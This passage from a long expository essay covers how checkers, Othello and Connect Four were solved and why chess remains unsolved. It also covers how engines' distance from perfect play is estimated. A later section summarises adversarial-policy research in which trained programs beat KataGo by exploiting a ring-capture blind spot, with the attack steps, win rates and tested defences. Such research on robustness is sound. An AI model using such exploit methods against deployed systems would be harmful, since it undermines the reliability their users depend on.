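That makes 19 openings, fewer than the roughly 50 Schaeffer had estimated in 2005 that the proof would need. There are around 300 ways to play the first three ply, but more than 100 reach the same positions as others in a different move order, and alpha-beta reasoning makes all but 19 of the others irrelevant. The White Doctor was not among the 19. IEEE Spectrum reported that all 19 openings are draws, but the team proved that for only seven. One is a loss for Black, and for the other eleven the team showed only that Black cannot win.

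The solvers handled about 15.1 million positions for these openings. The team later removed those that the final proof did not need, which left 3.3 million. Nobody could have known in advance which positions would be unnecessary.

### What remains open in tournament checkers

Tournament players draw their first three ply by lot, so one side may already have a lost position before either player chooses a move. Players count 174 possible openings, excluding duplicates and those that lose a piece at once. The Checker Maven's *KingsRow Digs Into the Last of the "Lost" 3-Move Ballots* (2005) explains that organisers originally considered 137 of these playable and had since raised the number to 156. Players believed the other 18 were lost for one side.

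Chang (2007) reported in the New York Times in July that the team had solved 21 of the 156. That count may include openings for which it had only a bound. In April 2007, the project had promised on its University of Alberta *News* page that the computations would continue until all the three-move openings were solved. The page's last entry, from December 2007, mentions no further openings, and the project's list of milestones also stops that year. There is no sign that the team solved the rest.

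Others have produced strong evidence about openings, but not proof. In 2005 Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers engine KingsRow, used it to analyse the 18 supposedly lost openings. After three days most had scores of around 90, on a scale where 100 means an almost certain loss. Three still had low scores, including the 12–16 23–19 line that Schaeffer's team had avoided. Gilbert later built a book of opening analysis that found a draw against nearly every attack in one well-known line. The Checker Maven reported his warning that such findings "don't constitute absolute proof". For most tournament openings, players therefore still rely on engine analysis.

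### Checking the computation

A computation that runs for years on many machines will have errors. While building the databases, the team dealt with a faulty processor, bad memory and a disk crash. At least once a month, a file changed while being copied over the network. To catch errors, the programs calculated a check number from each block of data, then recalculated it and compared the two whenever they read the block again. Verification took about 40% of the time spent on the databases, more than any other step.

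In October 2001, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice independently computed the eight-piece databases. When Schaeffer's team compared Chinook's results with theirs, a few thousand of Chinook's values for seven-piece positions turned out to be wrong, although they had passed every test. Such tests check that each value agrees with the values of the positions one move later, but wrong values can also agree with one another. For example, two positions might each have only one legal move, which leads to the other. Marking one as a win for the player to move and the other as a loss would pass the test, but the game is really a draw because the moves would repeat forever.

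After this, the team regarded independent computation as the best check. By 2005, Gilbert had confirmed the nine-piece databases and 30% of the ten-piece ones. He told The Checker Maven that his own ten-piece database covers positions with up to five pieces on each side, so it could not check those with six against four. For the forward search, the team rechecked many values from the White Doctor proof with a different solver, but it had written that solver itself. The published accounts do not describe anyone outside the team repeating the whole forward search, so this half of the proof is less well tested.

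The team argued that a remaining error would probably not matter, because a wrong value for one position 40 ply from the start was extremely unlikely to change the value of the game. This is a good reason to trust the result, since a player who loses one drawing move often has another. It is a weaker defence of the proof, which may contain only one reply for that player and would have a gap if that reply failed. The argument also applies best to isolated errors, but a bug can affect thousands of related positions, as the seven-piece error did.

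### When the value depends on the past

Repeated positions caused a subtler problem, which programmers call graph-history interaction. Suppose the search passes through position A and later reaches position B, where White can avoid losing only by returning to A. That would repeat A, so the program records B as a draw. Later the search reaches B by a route that did not pass through A. White's return to A is then not a repetition, and if Black has a winning move there, the stored draw is wrong for this route.

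Kishimoto and Müller (2005), in *A solution to the GHI problem for depth-first proof-number search*, note that this problem occasionally makes game programs return incorrect solutions. Both belonged to the checkers team, and the solvers used a remedy the two had developed. As a simpler precaution, the manager did not save any value that might depend unsafely on a repetition. This sometimes meant searching the tree again, but the solvers did not have to repeat their work.

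Contributors to *Graph History Interaction Problem*, a thread on the programmers' forum TalkChess, could not tell exactly how the remedy applied to the alpha-beta program. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because that program supplied proved wins and losses but never proved draws, and a mistaken draw by repetition cannot by itself create a forced win.

### A proof no person can read

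Schaeffer told Chang that the result was "a computational proof" and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof". Chang explained that nobody could check every calculation. The team compared its proof to that of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians proved the theorem with a computer in 1976, and some of their colleagues distrusted the proof for that reason.

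People can still inspect parts of the checkers proof. The team put the White Doctor analysis online and, according to the University of Alberta's *Historical News*, invited players to look for flaws. The team admitted that the program had not followed some easily won lines far enough. An inspection in August 2004 had found that the proof left out some positions in which one side was ahead by seven or more pieces. Correcting this took until January 2005.

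The team also compared the proof with *Basic Checkers*, Richard Fortman's standard book on the openings. The book gives 428 positions from the White Doctor, and the proof did not contradict its verdict on any of them. However, some of the positions were not in the proof and for others the proof gave only a bound, so not every verdict could be fully checked. In 2007 the team compared the main lines of the full proof with human analysis and found only minor errors, all in the human analysis.

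Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist at Maastricht University who had seen the details, told Scientific American that the result was "close to 100 percent" certain. That seems fair, since grandmasters had expected a draw, outsiders had confirmed large parts of the databases, and the sampled lines had passed checks. Checking the result has since become harder because the project's home page, the University of Alberta's *World Man-Machine Checkers Champion*, now marks both the proof and the database queries as disabled.

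### What people contributed

For each opening, the team gave the manager one line of play that was best for both sides according to the human literature. The manager solved the last position in this line, then worked back one ply at a time. Schaeffer and Lake had already tried this approach on a game that Chinook lost in 1990. They worked back from the position at move 36, where Chinook resigned, and proved that its tenth move had been the losing mistake.

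The program did not need such a line of play to complete the proof, but Schaeffer and colleagues reported that without one it spent considerable effort "flailing about" in search of the important moves. In 2007 they still called the line an important but inessential aid. Martin Bryant, a checkers expert who had written a strong checkers program, helped choose the lines when the team first planned the proof.

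Human knowledge also shaped Chinook's estimates, which guided the manager. The 1996 version added up 25 weighted features of a position, and the programmers settled on the features and weights after long discussions with an expert. Human opinion about the opening 12–16 23–19 also helped determine which openings to solve.

If any of this advice had been wrong, the computation would have taken longer, but the result would have been the same. The program still had to prove the value of a recommended move, and the finished proof did not rely on estimates. The algorithms were also a human contribution, but an error in them, such as a mistake in handling repeated positions, could have made the proof invalid.

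Over some 75 years, analysts of the White Doctor had concluded that Black must give up a piece early to relieve the pressure and could then barely hold a draw. The proof confirmed that the sacrifice draws. The team did not use computer time to check whether Black could also draw without it, so the analysts' claim that Black must sacrifice remains unproved.

Murray Campbell, who helped create Deep Blue, told Scientific American that the checkers solver "can't 'explain' what it knows". Van den Herik thought the results would be of little use to players until researchers turned them into rules a person could follow.

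## Why chess has not been solved

In its 2007 announcement, Schaeffer's team said it expected chess to stay unsolved for a long time without new technology, because the number of positions in chess is roughly the square of the number in checkers. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, which would give chess about 2.5 × 10⁴¹, and chess probably has even more. In 2021 the computer scientist John Tromp estimated that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions, which is nearly 50,000 times Kasparov's figure of 10⁴⁰ and about 10²⁴ times the number in checkers.

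The number of positions is only part of the reason chess has not been solved. Go-moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row on a 15-by-15 board, may have more than 10¹⁰⁰ positions, yet Allis solved it in 1992.

### Positions and decisions

Allis measured the difficulty of a game in two ways. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions that can be reached from the starting position. Game-tree complexity is the number of end points in a full search that goes just deep enough to establish the game's value.

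Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work out both the number of positions and the size of the game tree. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a cross or a nought, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 patterns. Only 6,046 of these have a possible number of crosses and noughts, and excluding those in which play continued after a win leaves 5,478 positions. The game tree is much larger. There are nine options for the first move, eight for the second, and so on, which gives roughly 9! = 362,880 end points.

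For larger games, Allis estimated the size of the game tree by raising the average number of moves per position to the power of the average length of a game. Checkers has about 2.8 moves per position and lasts about 70 ply, and 2.8⁷⁰ is about 10³¹. Chess has about 35 moves per position and lasts about 80 ply, which gives about 10¹²³.

The table uses Allis's 1994 estimates, except for the numbers of positions in Connect Four, checkers and chess. The Connect Four figure is an exact count, and *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) confirmed it. Allis had estimated 10¹⁴, about 22 times too many, so his other estimates may be similarly rough.

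| Game | Positions | Game-tree complexity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Men's Morris | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | Solved in 1993, a draw |
| Awari | 10¹² | 10³² | Strongly solved |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | 10²¹ | Strongly solved, a win for the first player |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 10³¹ | Weakly solved, a draw |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | Weakly solved, a draw |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 10¹²³ | Unsolved |
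| Go | 10¹⁷² | 10³⁶⁰ | Unsolved |

A game is easier to solve if it has few positions or a small game tree. Nine Men's Morris has a far larger game tree than checkers, but it has so few positions that Ralph Gasser could compute a table covering every position after the opening phase.

Schaeffer and colleagues used a slightly different second measure, decision complexity, meaning how hard it is to choose a correct move. Some writers, including Hsu (2015) in *Two-player games*, treat this as another name for game-tree complexity, but go-moku shows that the two can differ. Its game tree has about 10⁷⁰ end points, far more than checkers, but Schaeffer's team classed its decision complexity as low. A player can often make one threat after another, each of which leaves the opponent only a few sensible replies, and Allis's program concentrated on such sequences. Chess has both high decision complexity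 and a very large number of positions. A survey by van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) concluded that decision complexity matters more than the number of positions in determining whether a game can be solved.

### What checkers had and chess lacks

In checkers, forced captures quickly led games into the endgame databases. Captures in chess are usually optional, and Allis noted that most games are decided long before an endgame table becomes useful. A chess search would therefore have to go much deeper to reach a known value.

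Losing chess, a variant with the same board and pieces as chess, shows how much compulsory capture helps in solving a game. Players must capture when they can, and each tries to lose all their pieces. Mark Watkins weakly solved it by computer and found that White wins by starting with 1.e3.

Checkers also had few enough positions for the databases to cover a useful part of the game. They cover positions with up to ten of the 24 starting pieces, or 42%. The largest complete chess tables cover positions with up to seven of the 32 starting pieces, or 22%.

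A proof that chess is a draw would need only one adequate reply at each of the defender's turns, as in checkers. This roughly halves the exponent of the game-tree complexity, from 31 to about 15 in checkers and from 123 to about 62 in chess. But 10⁶² is still more than the number of chess positions, because a position appears in the tree once for every order of moves that leads to it. With enough memory, a program could avoid that repetition, so the number of positions is the better basis for an estimate.

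### Chess endings with seven and eight pieces

Chess tablebases come from the same backward analysis as the checkers databases. The piece counts include both kings, so a king and queen against a king and rook is a four-piece ending.

Even that ending surprised experts, who had believed that the rook had to stay close to its king, or the queen would soon attack both at once and win the rook. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports that computers showed the rook could often move away safely and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who had computed the ending for his program Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win it with the queen. Under chess's fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Browne failed at the first attempt, but after much study he tried again and captured the rook on move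 50.

The seven-piece Lomonosov tables, computed on a supercomputer in Moscow, take up 140 terabytes. A later format called Syzygy, which records progress towards the next capture or pawn move instead of the distance to checkmate, reduced this to 18.4 terabytes. The longest known win with seven pieces takes 549 moves if the players ignore the fifty-move rule. In 2022 Marc Bourzutschky, working on the unfinished eight-piece tables, found a win that takes 584 moves. Regan thought no one could estimate when those tables would be finished.

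Eight-piece tables should be about 95 times as large as seven-piece ones. The eighth piece can be any of ten kinds, because there are five types besides the king and two colours, and it can stand on any of 57 free squares. Multiplying these numbers counts each position about six times, because any of the six pieces besides the kings could be the one added last, so the number of positions grows by a factor of about 10 × 57 / 6 = 95. As a check, seven-piece tables should by the same rule be about 17,000 times as large as five-piece ones. Regan gives sizes of 140 terabytes for seven pieces and 7.1 gigabytes for five, in tables that record the distance to mate, which is a ratio of about 20,000.

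By this rule, eight-piece tables in the compact format would need about 1,700 terabytes, which is large but not absurd. Covering the same share of the pieces as the checkers databases would take 13-piece tables, which would need about 1.4 trillion terabytes.

### Othello without endgame tables

In 1994 Allis called the chance of an early solution to Othello "extremely remote". Players fill the board instead of emptying it, so the number of positions grows for most of the game and endgame databases are impractical. He thought only undiscovered structure in the game could lead to a solution in the coming decades.

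Takizawa solved it 29 years later by searching forward, with no such discovery. What made this possible was that every move in Othello fills a square, so a game lasts at most 60 moves, not counting passes. He used a modified version of Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, as follows:

1. He listed all the positions with 50 empty squares in which a player could move, counting mirror images and rotations once. There were 2,958,551, and Edax spent ten seconds estimating each.
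2. From these he chose 2,587 positions and predicted a value for each. If all the predictions were correct, the game had to be a draw.
3. To test a prediction, another program selected positions with 36 empty squares whose values would be enough to prove it.
4. Edax searched those positions to the end of the game. If a result differed from the estimate, the program selected more positions, and the process continued until the proof was complete.

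All 2,587 predictions were correct. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and examined 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in the process. At the speed Takizawa reports, this search would take one 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years, or 10,000 cores about seven weeks.

As in checkers, much of this effort went into positions where one side was clearly winning. Edax took unusually long on some of them, perhaps because its estimates contain systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. Takizawa concluded that trusting every estimate above some threshold would not justify claiming even an approximate solution.

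He could not rule out a hardware fault, but most of the computation ran on machines whose memory detects and corrects errors. He also published the data and programs so that others could repeat the work. His paper does not report that anyone outside the project had done so.

### A complete table for Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. James Allen and Allis solved it independently in 1988, within about two weeks of each other. Tromp later used about 40,000 hours of computer time to calculate the value of every position with eight discs on the board. An ordinary search could work out the result of any game from there, so the game was in effect strongly solved. But researchers thought a table of every position was out of reach.

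Böck produced a table covering all 4,531,985,219,092 Connect Four positions in 47 hours, using a single core of a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. The table takes up 89.6 gigabytes, so each byte covers about 50 positions.

His program processed positions in large sets, using binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the board. When two parts of a chart are identical, the program keeps only one copy, so a single chart can describe billions of positions. The program first worked forward, building a chart of all the positions that could arise after each ply, then worked backward from the full board, dividing each set into wins, draws and losses.

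Earlier researchers had used the same approach but ran out of memory. Böck's main improvement was a more compact description of the board, which used 50 yes-or-no variables instead of 85.

In Connect Four, which has been solved, the opening move in the centre column wins with perfect play, two of the other six draw and four lose. The win takes 41 ply against the best defence, one fewer than it takes to fill the board. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves, and nobody has proved whether any of them wins, draws or loses.

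The computing time this method needs also grows quickly. Connect Four with one extra row has about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ positions, and Böck's program took almost two days just to count them.

### The checkers method at chess scale

The forward search in checkers examined about 10¹⁴ positions, and the search in Othello examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The number needed for a chess proof depends on how the work grows with the size of the game. The estimates below use Tromp's figure of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ chess positions and assume that each core examines 36 million positions a second, as in the Othello calculation. That speed is generous for chess, because its rules for moving pieces are more complicated than Othello's.

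| Assumption | Positions to examine | Time on a million cores |
|---|---|---|
| The search examines the same share of positions as in checkers, one in five million | 10³⁸ | 10¹⁷ years |
| The exponent grows in proportion, as it did from checkers to Othello | 10³⁰ | 900 million years |
| The search always tries the right move first and examines only the square root of the number of positions | 2 × 10²² | 20 years |

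The middle estimate seems the most reasonable. In checkers, the exponent of the number of positions examined was about 68% of the exponent of the number of possible positions. In Othello it was about 65%. Applying those percentages to chess gives between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ positions to examine. But two games are very little evidence for a general rule, and both had helpful features that chess lacks. Checkers had its databases and forced captures, and Othello had a fixed limit on the length of a game. The middle estimate in effect assumes that chess researchers would find something equally useful. A 13-piece tablebase might be enough, but it would be too large for anyone to store.

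The estimate of 20 years is unrealistic because it assumes that the program already knows the best moves. The searches in checkers and Othello examined thousands of times more positions than the square root of the number possible in each game. The estimate does show why size alone cannot prove that chess is unsolvable. In 1965 Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued from physical limits on speed and memory that no computer would ever examine the whole game tree of chess. But a proof does not need the whole tree, and Bremermann left open the possibility that a program could play perfectly or almost perfectly while searching much less.

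Even if computer speed doubled every two years, it would take about 60 years to reduce 900 million years of work to one year. Takizawa speculated that chess might be the next great game to be weakly solved, but he thought this might require a theoretical breakthrough as well as more computing power. Schaeffer thought even attempting it would require something like quantum computing, although he said he had learned from checkers never to underestimate technology.

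### Why theorems about larger boards do not settle the matter

Computer scientists have proved that chess is hard in a precise sense, but the proofs concern boards of any size, with extra pieces. Regan explains that, for any program that uses a limited amount of memory, one can set up a chess position that is a win exactly when the program finishes with a particular answer. The board needs to be only moderately larger than the amount of memory. Anyone who could quickly solve all such positions could therefore also quickly solve a huge range of other problems.

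If the fifty-move rule is extended to larger boards, chess is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (in technical terms, it is complete for polynomial space). Without the rule, it is harder still. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play then grows exponentially with the size of the board.

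These results describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the board, not how hard the game is on any single board. A method that takes 2ᴺ steps on an N-by-N board is impractical when N is 1,000 but takes only 256 steps when N is 8. For the ordinary starting position, one of three one-line programs, which print "White wins", "Black wins" and "draw", already gives the right answer. The theorems don't measure how hard it is to find out which one.

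Checkers and Othello are also provably hard as the board grows, yet both have been solved on the 8-by-8 board. For Connect Four, Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann proved that, with their encoding of the board, the decision diagrams grow exponentially with board size. Researchers wrongly concluded that the method could not handle the standard board, and Böck later used it to solve that board on a desktop computer.

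Regan agrees that the theorems don't settle the 8-by-8 game, but he considers them a strong hint, and the enormous size of the tablebases supports this view. The tablebases are better evidence because they at least concern the actual board.

### Why most people think chess is a draw

Regan describes the belief that chess is a draw as nearly universal. One reason is that a small advantage often isn't enough to win. A king and a single bishop or knight can't force checkmate against a bare king, and many endings with an extra pawn are drawn. White starts with only the advantage of the first move, which most players consider worth less than a pawn. The strongest engines also draw a great many of their games against each other.

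Results from other games offer some support for the view that chess is a draw. Checkers and Othello are both draws, as experts expected, and so is Gardner's minichess, a version of chess on a 5-by-5 board. But the first player wins in Connect Four, go-moku and losing chess, so the advantage of moving first can be enough to win.

None of this amounts to a proof, because a proof would also have to cover moves that no strong player would consider, and experience comes mostly from sensible games. Experience can also mislead experts for a long time, as it did about the rook and the queen.

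Claude Shannon, who wrote one of the first papers on computer chess in 1950, gave a simple argument that comes close to half of a proof that chess is a draw. If players could pass instead of moving, White could always get at least a draw. If he had a winning first move, he could play it. If not, he could pass, and Black would have no winning move either, because he would face the same position with the colours reversed.

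Real chess does not allow passing, and sometimes every legal move makes a player's position worse. Hardly anyone believes that the starting position is like this for White, but nobody has proved that it isn't, so in principle Black might be able to force a win.

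## Stronger than any human but not proved perfect

A program can beat every human and still be far from perfect. It can also play almost perfectly without anyone having proved it.

The board game Go shows how large the first of these gaps can be. Two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, by four games to one. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) reports an estimate that this AlphaGo would need a three-stone head start to match today's KataGo, widely regarded as the strongest Go program. A perfect player might be able to give AlphaGo an even larger head start.

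Beating a champion does not always show that a program is the better player. In 1979 the backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. Hans Berliner, who wrote the program, went through the games and concluded that Villa had played better. The program had missed the best play in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a choice, but luck with the dice can easily decide a short match. Deep Blue's 1997 chess match against Kasparov (two wins, three draws and a loss) was also too short to establish which of them was stronger.

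### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

In 1990 Schaeffer's checkers program, Chinook, finished second to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in the US national championship, which earned it the right to challenge him for the world title. The American and English checkers federations refused to approve the match, and Tinsley resigned his title in protest. The federations then created a separate title, the World Man-Machine Championship.

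| Year | Opponent | Chinook's wins | Chinook's losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Marion Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| 1994 | Marion Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1995 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Tinsley won the 1992 match, but Chinook won two games, the first any program had won against a reigning world champion outside an exhibition match. In the 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew after six draws because of poor health, and the title passed to Chinook, which had never beaten him in a match. Doctors diagnosed Tinsley with cancer the following week, and he died eight months later.

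By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player. When it retired from human competition in 1997, it was rated about 200 points above the best of them. Checkers was not proved to be a draw until 2007, so the proof did not end the contest between people and machines.

Chinook's results also show why it is hard to tell a very strong player from a perfect one in a game that is a draw with perfect play. A lead of 200 rating points predicts a score of about 24 from 32 games, but Chinook scored only 16½ against Lafferty, which corresponds to a lead of about 11 rating points. Chinook may have improved between 1995 and 1997, and one match is weak evidence. But a perfect program might not have scored much higher, because nobody can beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes.

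Other evidence also suggested that Chinook was close to perfect. In 1994 it searched at least 19 ply ahead on an average move and followed some lines to 45 ply. It could also look up the value of every position with up to eight pieces. In many games it could prove a draw before either side had made more than ten moves, and after that it no longer depended on estimates. It was most vulnerable in the opening, as in the 1990 game where it made the losing mistake on its tenth move.

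### Estimating the distance from perfect play

Chess engines cannot prove a result so early in the game, so researchers have to estimate how far they are from perfect play. Ratings alone are not much help. Regan reports that in 2017 no engine on a leading competition site was rated above 3230, while the highest rating any person had reached was 2882. This comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings against one another, not people.

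Engines are also still improving. Stockfish regularly wins engine championships, and its developers say that version 19 is stronger because of a redesigned neural network. They also removed a second, smaller network that had done badly in some positions. If the new version gets better results, the old one cannot have been perfect, but those results do not show how much room for improvement remains.

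**Checking moves against tablebases.** Guy Haworth proposed using endgame tables to test people and engines that can't consult the tables. The tester gives the engine a position with seven pieces or fewer, then looks up the position's value before and after the engine's move. If a won position has become a draw, the engine has made a mistake.

This test has a perfect standard for judging play. Regan has instead rated players by comparing their moves with those chosen by the engine Rybka 3. On this measure, Deep Blue played at about 2850 in its 1997 match and Kasparov at about 2585, with margins of error of 190 and 260 points respectively. But the method measures similarity to Rybka, so it cannot show how far Rybka itself is from perfect, and Regan thinks it probably stops distinguishing between players somewhere below 3100.

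Tablebases don't have that problem, but they cover only endings. An engine could play every seven-piece ending perfectly and still make losing mistakes with 30 pieces on the board. The choice of positions also matters, because randomly chosen endings include many that rarely occur in real games.

**Measuring what extra search gains.** An engine that already plays perfectly cannot improve its results against another perfect player by thinking longer. Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other at different search depths. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points at first, but in a later experiment the gains were smaller beyond a depth of seven.

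An engine that gains little from extra search can still be far from perfect, because it makes the same evaluation errors with or without that search. In an experiment that Regan describes, a modern engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster, so the old engine's main problem was evidently not a lack of computing power.

An engine can also stay on a wrong move for a long time before it finds the right one. In one well-known test position, Stockfish 8 settled on the key move only at a depth of 26 ply. Someone who had checked that its choice was stable at slightly lower depths could easily have concluded that the wrong move was correct.

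Go on a small 9-by-9 board is a more recent example. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the latest version of a large collection of computer analysis contains about 70% more data than the previous one. Most opening lines that KataGo had rated as draws kept that rating, but some other evaluations changed a great deal. The stable lines may well be correct, but the collection does not prove that they are.

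**Counting draws.** If chess is a draw, as most experts believe, an engine that can hold many draws against any opponent must be fairly close to the highest possible rating. Regan uses this to estimate a ceiling. Suppose an engine draws a share *d* of its games against every possible opponent and, at worst, loses all the others. Its score is then *d*/2, and the rating formula limits how far above it any opponent can be:

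maximum lead = 400 × log₁₀((2 − *d*) / *d*).

| Share of games the engine can always draw | Largest possible lead over it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 512 points |
| 50% | 191 points |
| 90% | 35 points |
| 99% | 3 points |

Regan thought chess engines might already be near perfect play, but that Go programs were probably further from it. A game of Go lasts over a hundred moves for each player, and a tiny difference can decide who wins.

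The weak point in this argument is the phrase "every possible opponent". Engines can draw with one another because they play well or because they overlook the same winning moves. Regan mentions that an engine might have to vary its moves at random, even choosing slightly worse ones, to stop an opponent from preparing to exploit a predictable weakness.

Engine championships often use openings that favour one side, because the ordinary starting position produces too many draws. Their overall draw rate is therefore the wrong number to put into the formula.

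### How KataGo loses to a weak player

KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches the most promising lines. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

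In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program, called an adversary, began with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary engine assumes its opponent will reply well. As the adversary improved, the researchers matched it against later versions of KataGo, and then let those versions search more.

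The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. Against KataGo without any search, it won 99.9% of games by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test. When they trained a second adversary against the corrected program, it found a more serious weakness:

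1. The adversary builds a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own.
2. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo has several chances to save the ring but does not take them. Its estimate of its own winning chances typically stays above 99%, often until one move before the capture.
4. The adversary captures the whole ring and wins the game.

Even a very large amount of search did not reliably prevent this.

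| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the last two figures could easily be off by ten percentage points. Even so, ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical remedy.

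The adversary is a weak Go player, even though the rating formula would put a player who scores 97.3% about 620 points above the opponent. *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, describes how Tony Wang, a novice Go player and one of the paper's lead authors, beat the adversary convincingly. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but it also played poorly by ordinary standards. A single rating for each player cannot describe these results, because amateurs can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

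People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to beat anyone. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Other people have since used it against several other strong Go programs.

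### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against new versions that used even a little search. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, though in a slightly different way.

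*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on these positions, which had more than doubled by then. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the new KataGo. The third was a Go program built with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the usual kind.

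| Defence | Games a newly trained adversary won at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training from hand-made examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A vision transformer | 78% |

The transformer program was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best human players, so the last figure does not show that transformers are more vulnerable, only that changing the type of network is not enough. The researchers suspect that self-play is the problem. A program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot has little chance to discover it.

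The defences did have some effect. When the version of KataGo produced by the nine rounds played at 512 visits, another adversary won 81% of its games against it, but at 4,096 visits the adversary won only 4%. It was easy to protect KataGo against any one fixed adversary, but a new one could succeed with a slightly different ring, even though a human player would see the same danger in both. One adversary used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits, which is well above the search KataGo needs to be superhuman.

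KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Judging by the 2025 experiments, this change alone is unlikely to remove the weakness. No Go program is yet known to have withstood newly trained adversaries in a comparable test.

A match in July 2026 showed how strong KataGo is when nobody exploits the weakness. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced it with a head start of two stones. He had put his chances of winning at about 10%, and according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts thought a person might need as many as six stones. Shin lost the first game but won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

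The result suggests that the gap between the best human and the machine was smaller than many experts had thought, though it did not make Shin the stronger player. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he said before the match that beating the machine in an even game was currently impossible. Afterwards, he was not confident that he could win consistently even with two stones. Pelrine is a far weaker player than Shin, but he had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap, because he knew exactly which mistake to aim for.

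Shin also said that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. This is a different kind of limitation, because a program in a lost position can pass up the chance to set a trap without strictly making a mistake.

### Average strength and the worst case

In 1998 the backgammon program TD-Gammon lost a 100-game match against the world champion, Malcolm Davis, by eight points. Davis and the program's author, Gerald Tesauro, analysed the games and concluded that the program may have played at a superhuman level apart from one terrible decision to raise the stakes, which probably lost it the match. A program that plays better than a champion on average can still lose because of one bad decision.

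Ratings are also averages that depend on which opponents a program faces. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Ordinary games between good players rarely test how a program responds to such strange play.

For limit hold'em poker, Bowling's team could calculate the most that any opponent could win against their strategy. Nobody can do this for Go, because it has too many positions. Training an adversary against the Go program KataGo gives only a minimum for how often an opponent can beat it. If the adversary wins 97% of its games, KataGo is at least that vulnerable, but if it wins none, a different adversary might still succeed.

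If the computation behind the checkers proof is correct, a program that follows the proof from the standard starting position cannot lose, whatever the opponent plays.

Chess engines have no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend testing strong programs for other games in the same way. If repeated attempts to train an adversary against a chess engine failed, we would have better reason to believe that the engine can hold its draws against anyone, but only a proof could rule out an untested opponent that beats it.

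## When a human contribution is worth nothing

A chess engine that nobody has proved perfect may make mistakes, so a person who consults it might improve on its play. The person's marginal contribution is the human-machine team's score minus the score of the same engine playing alone. If the engine scores 60% against a group of opponents and the team scores 62% against the same group, the person contributes two percentage points. If the team scores 57%, the contribution is minus three points, and the person would do better to accept all the engine's moves.

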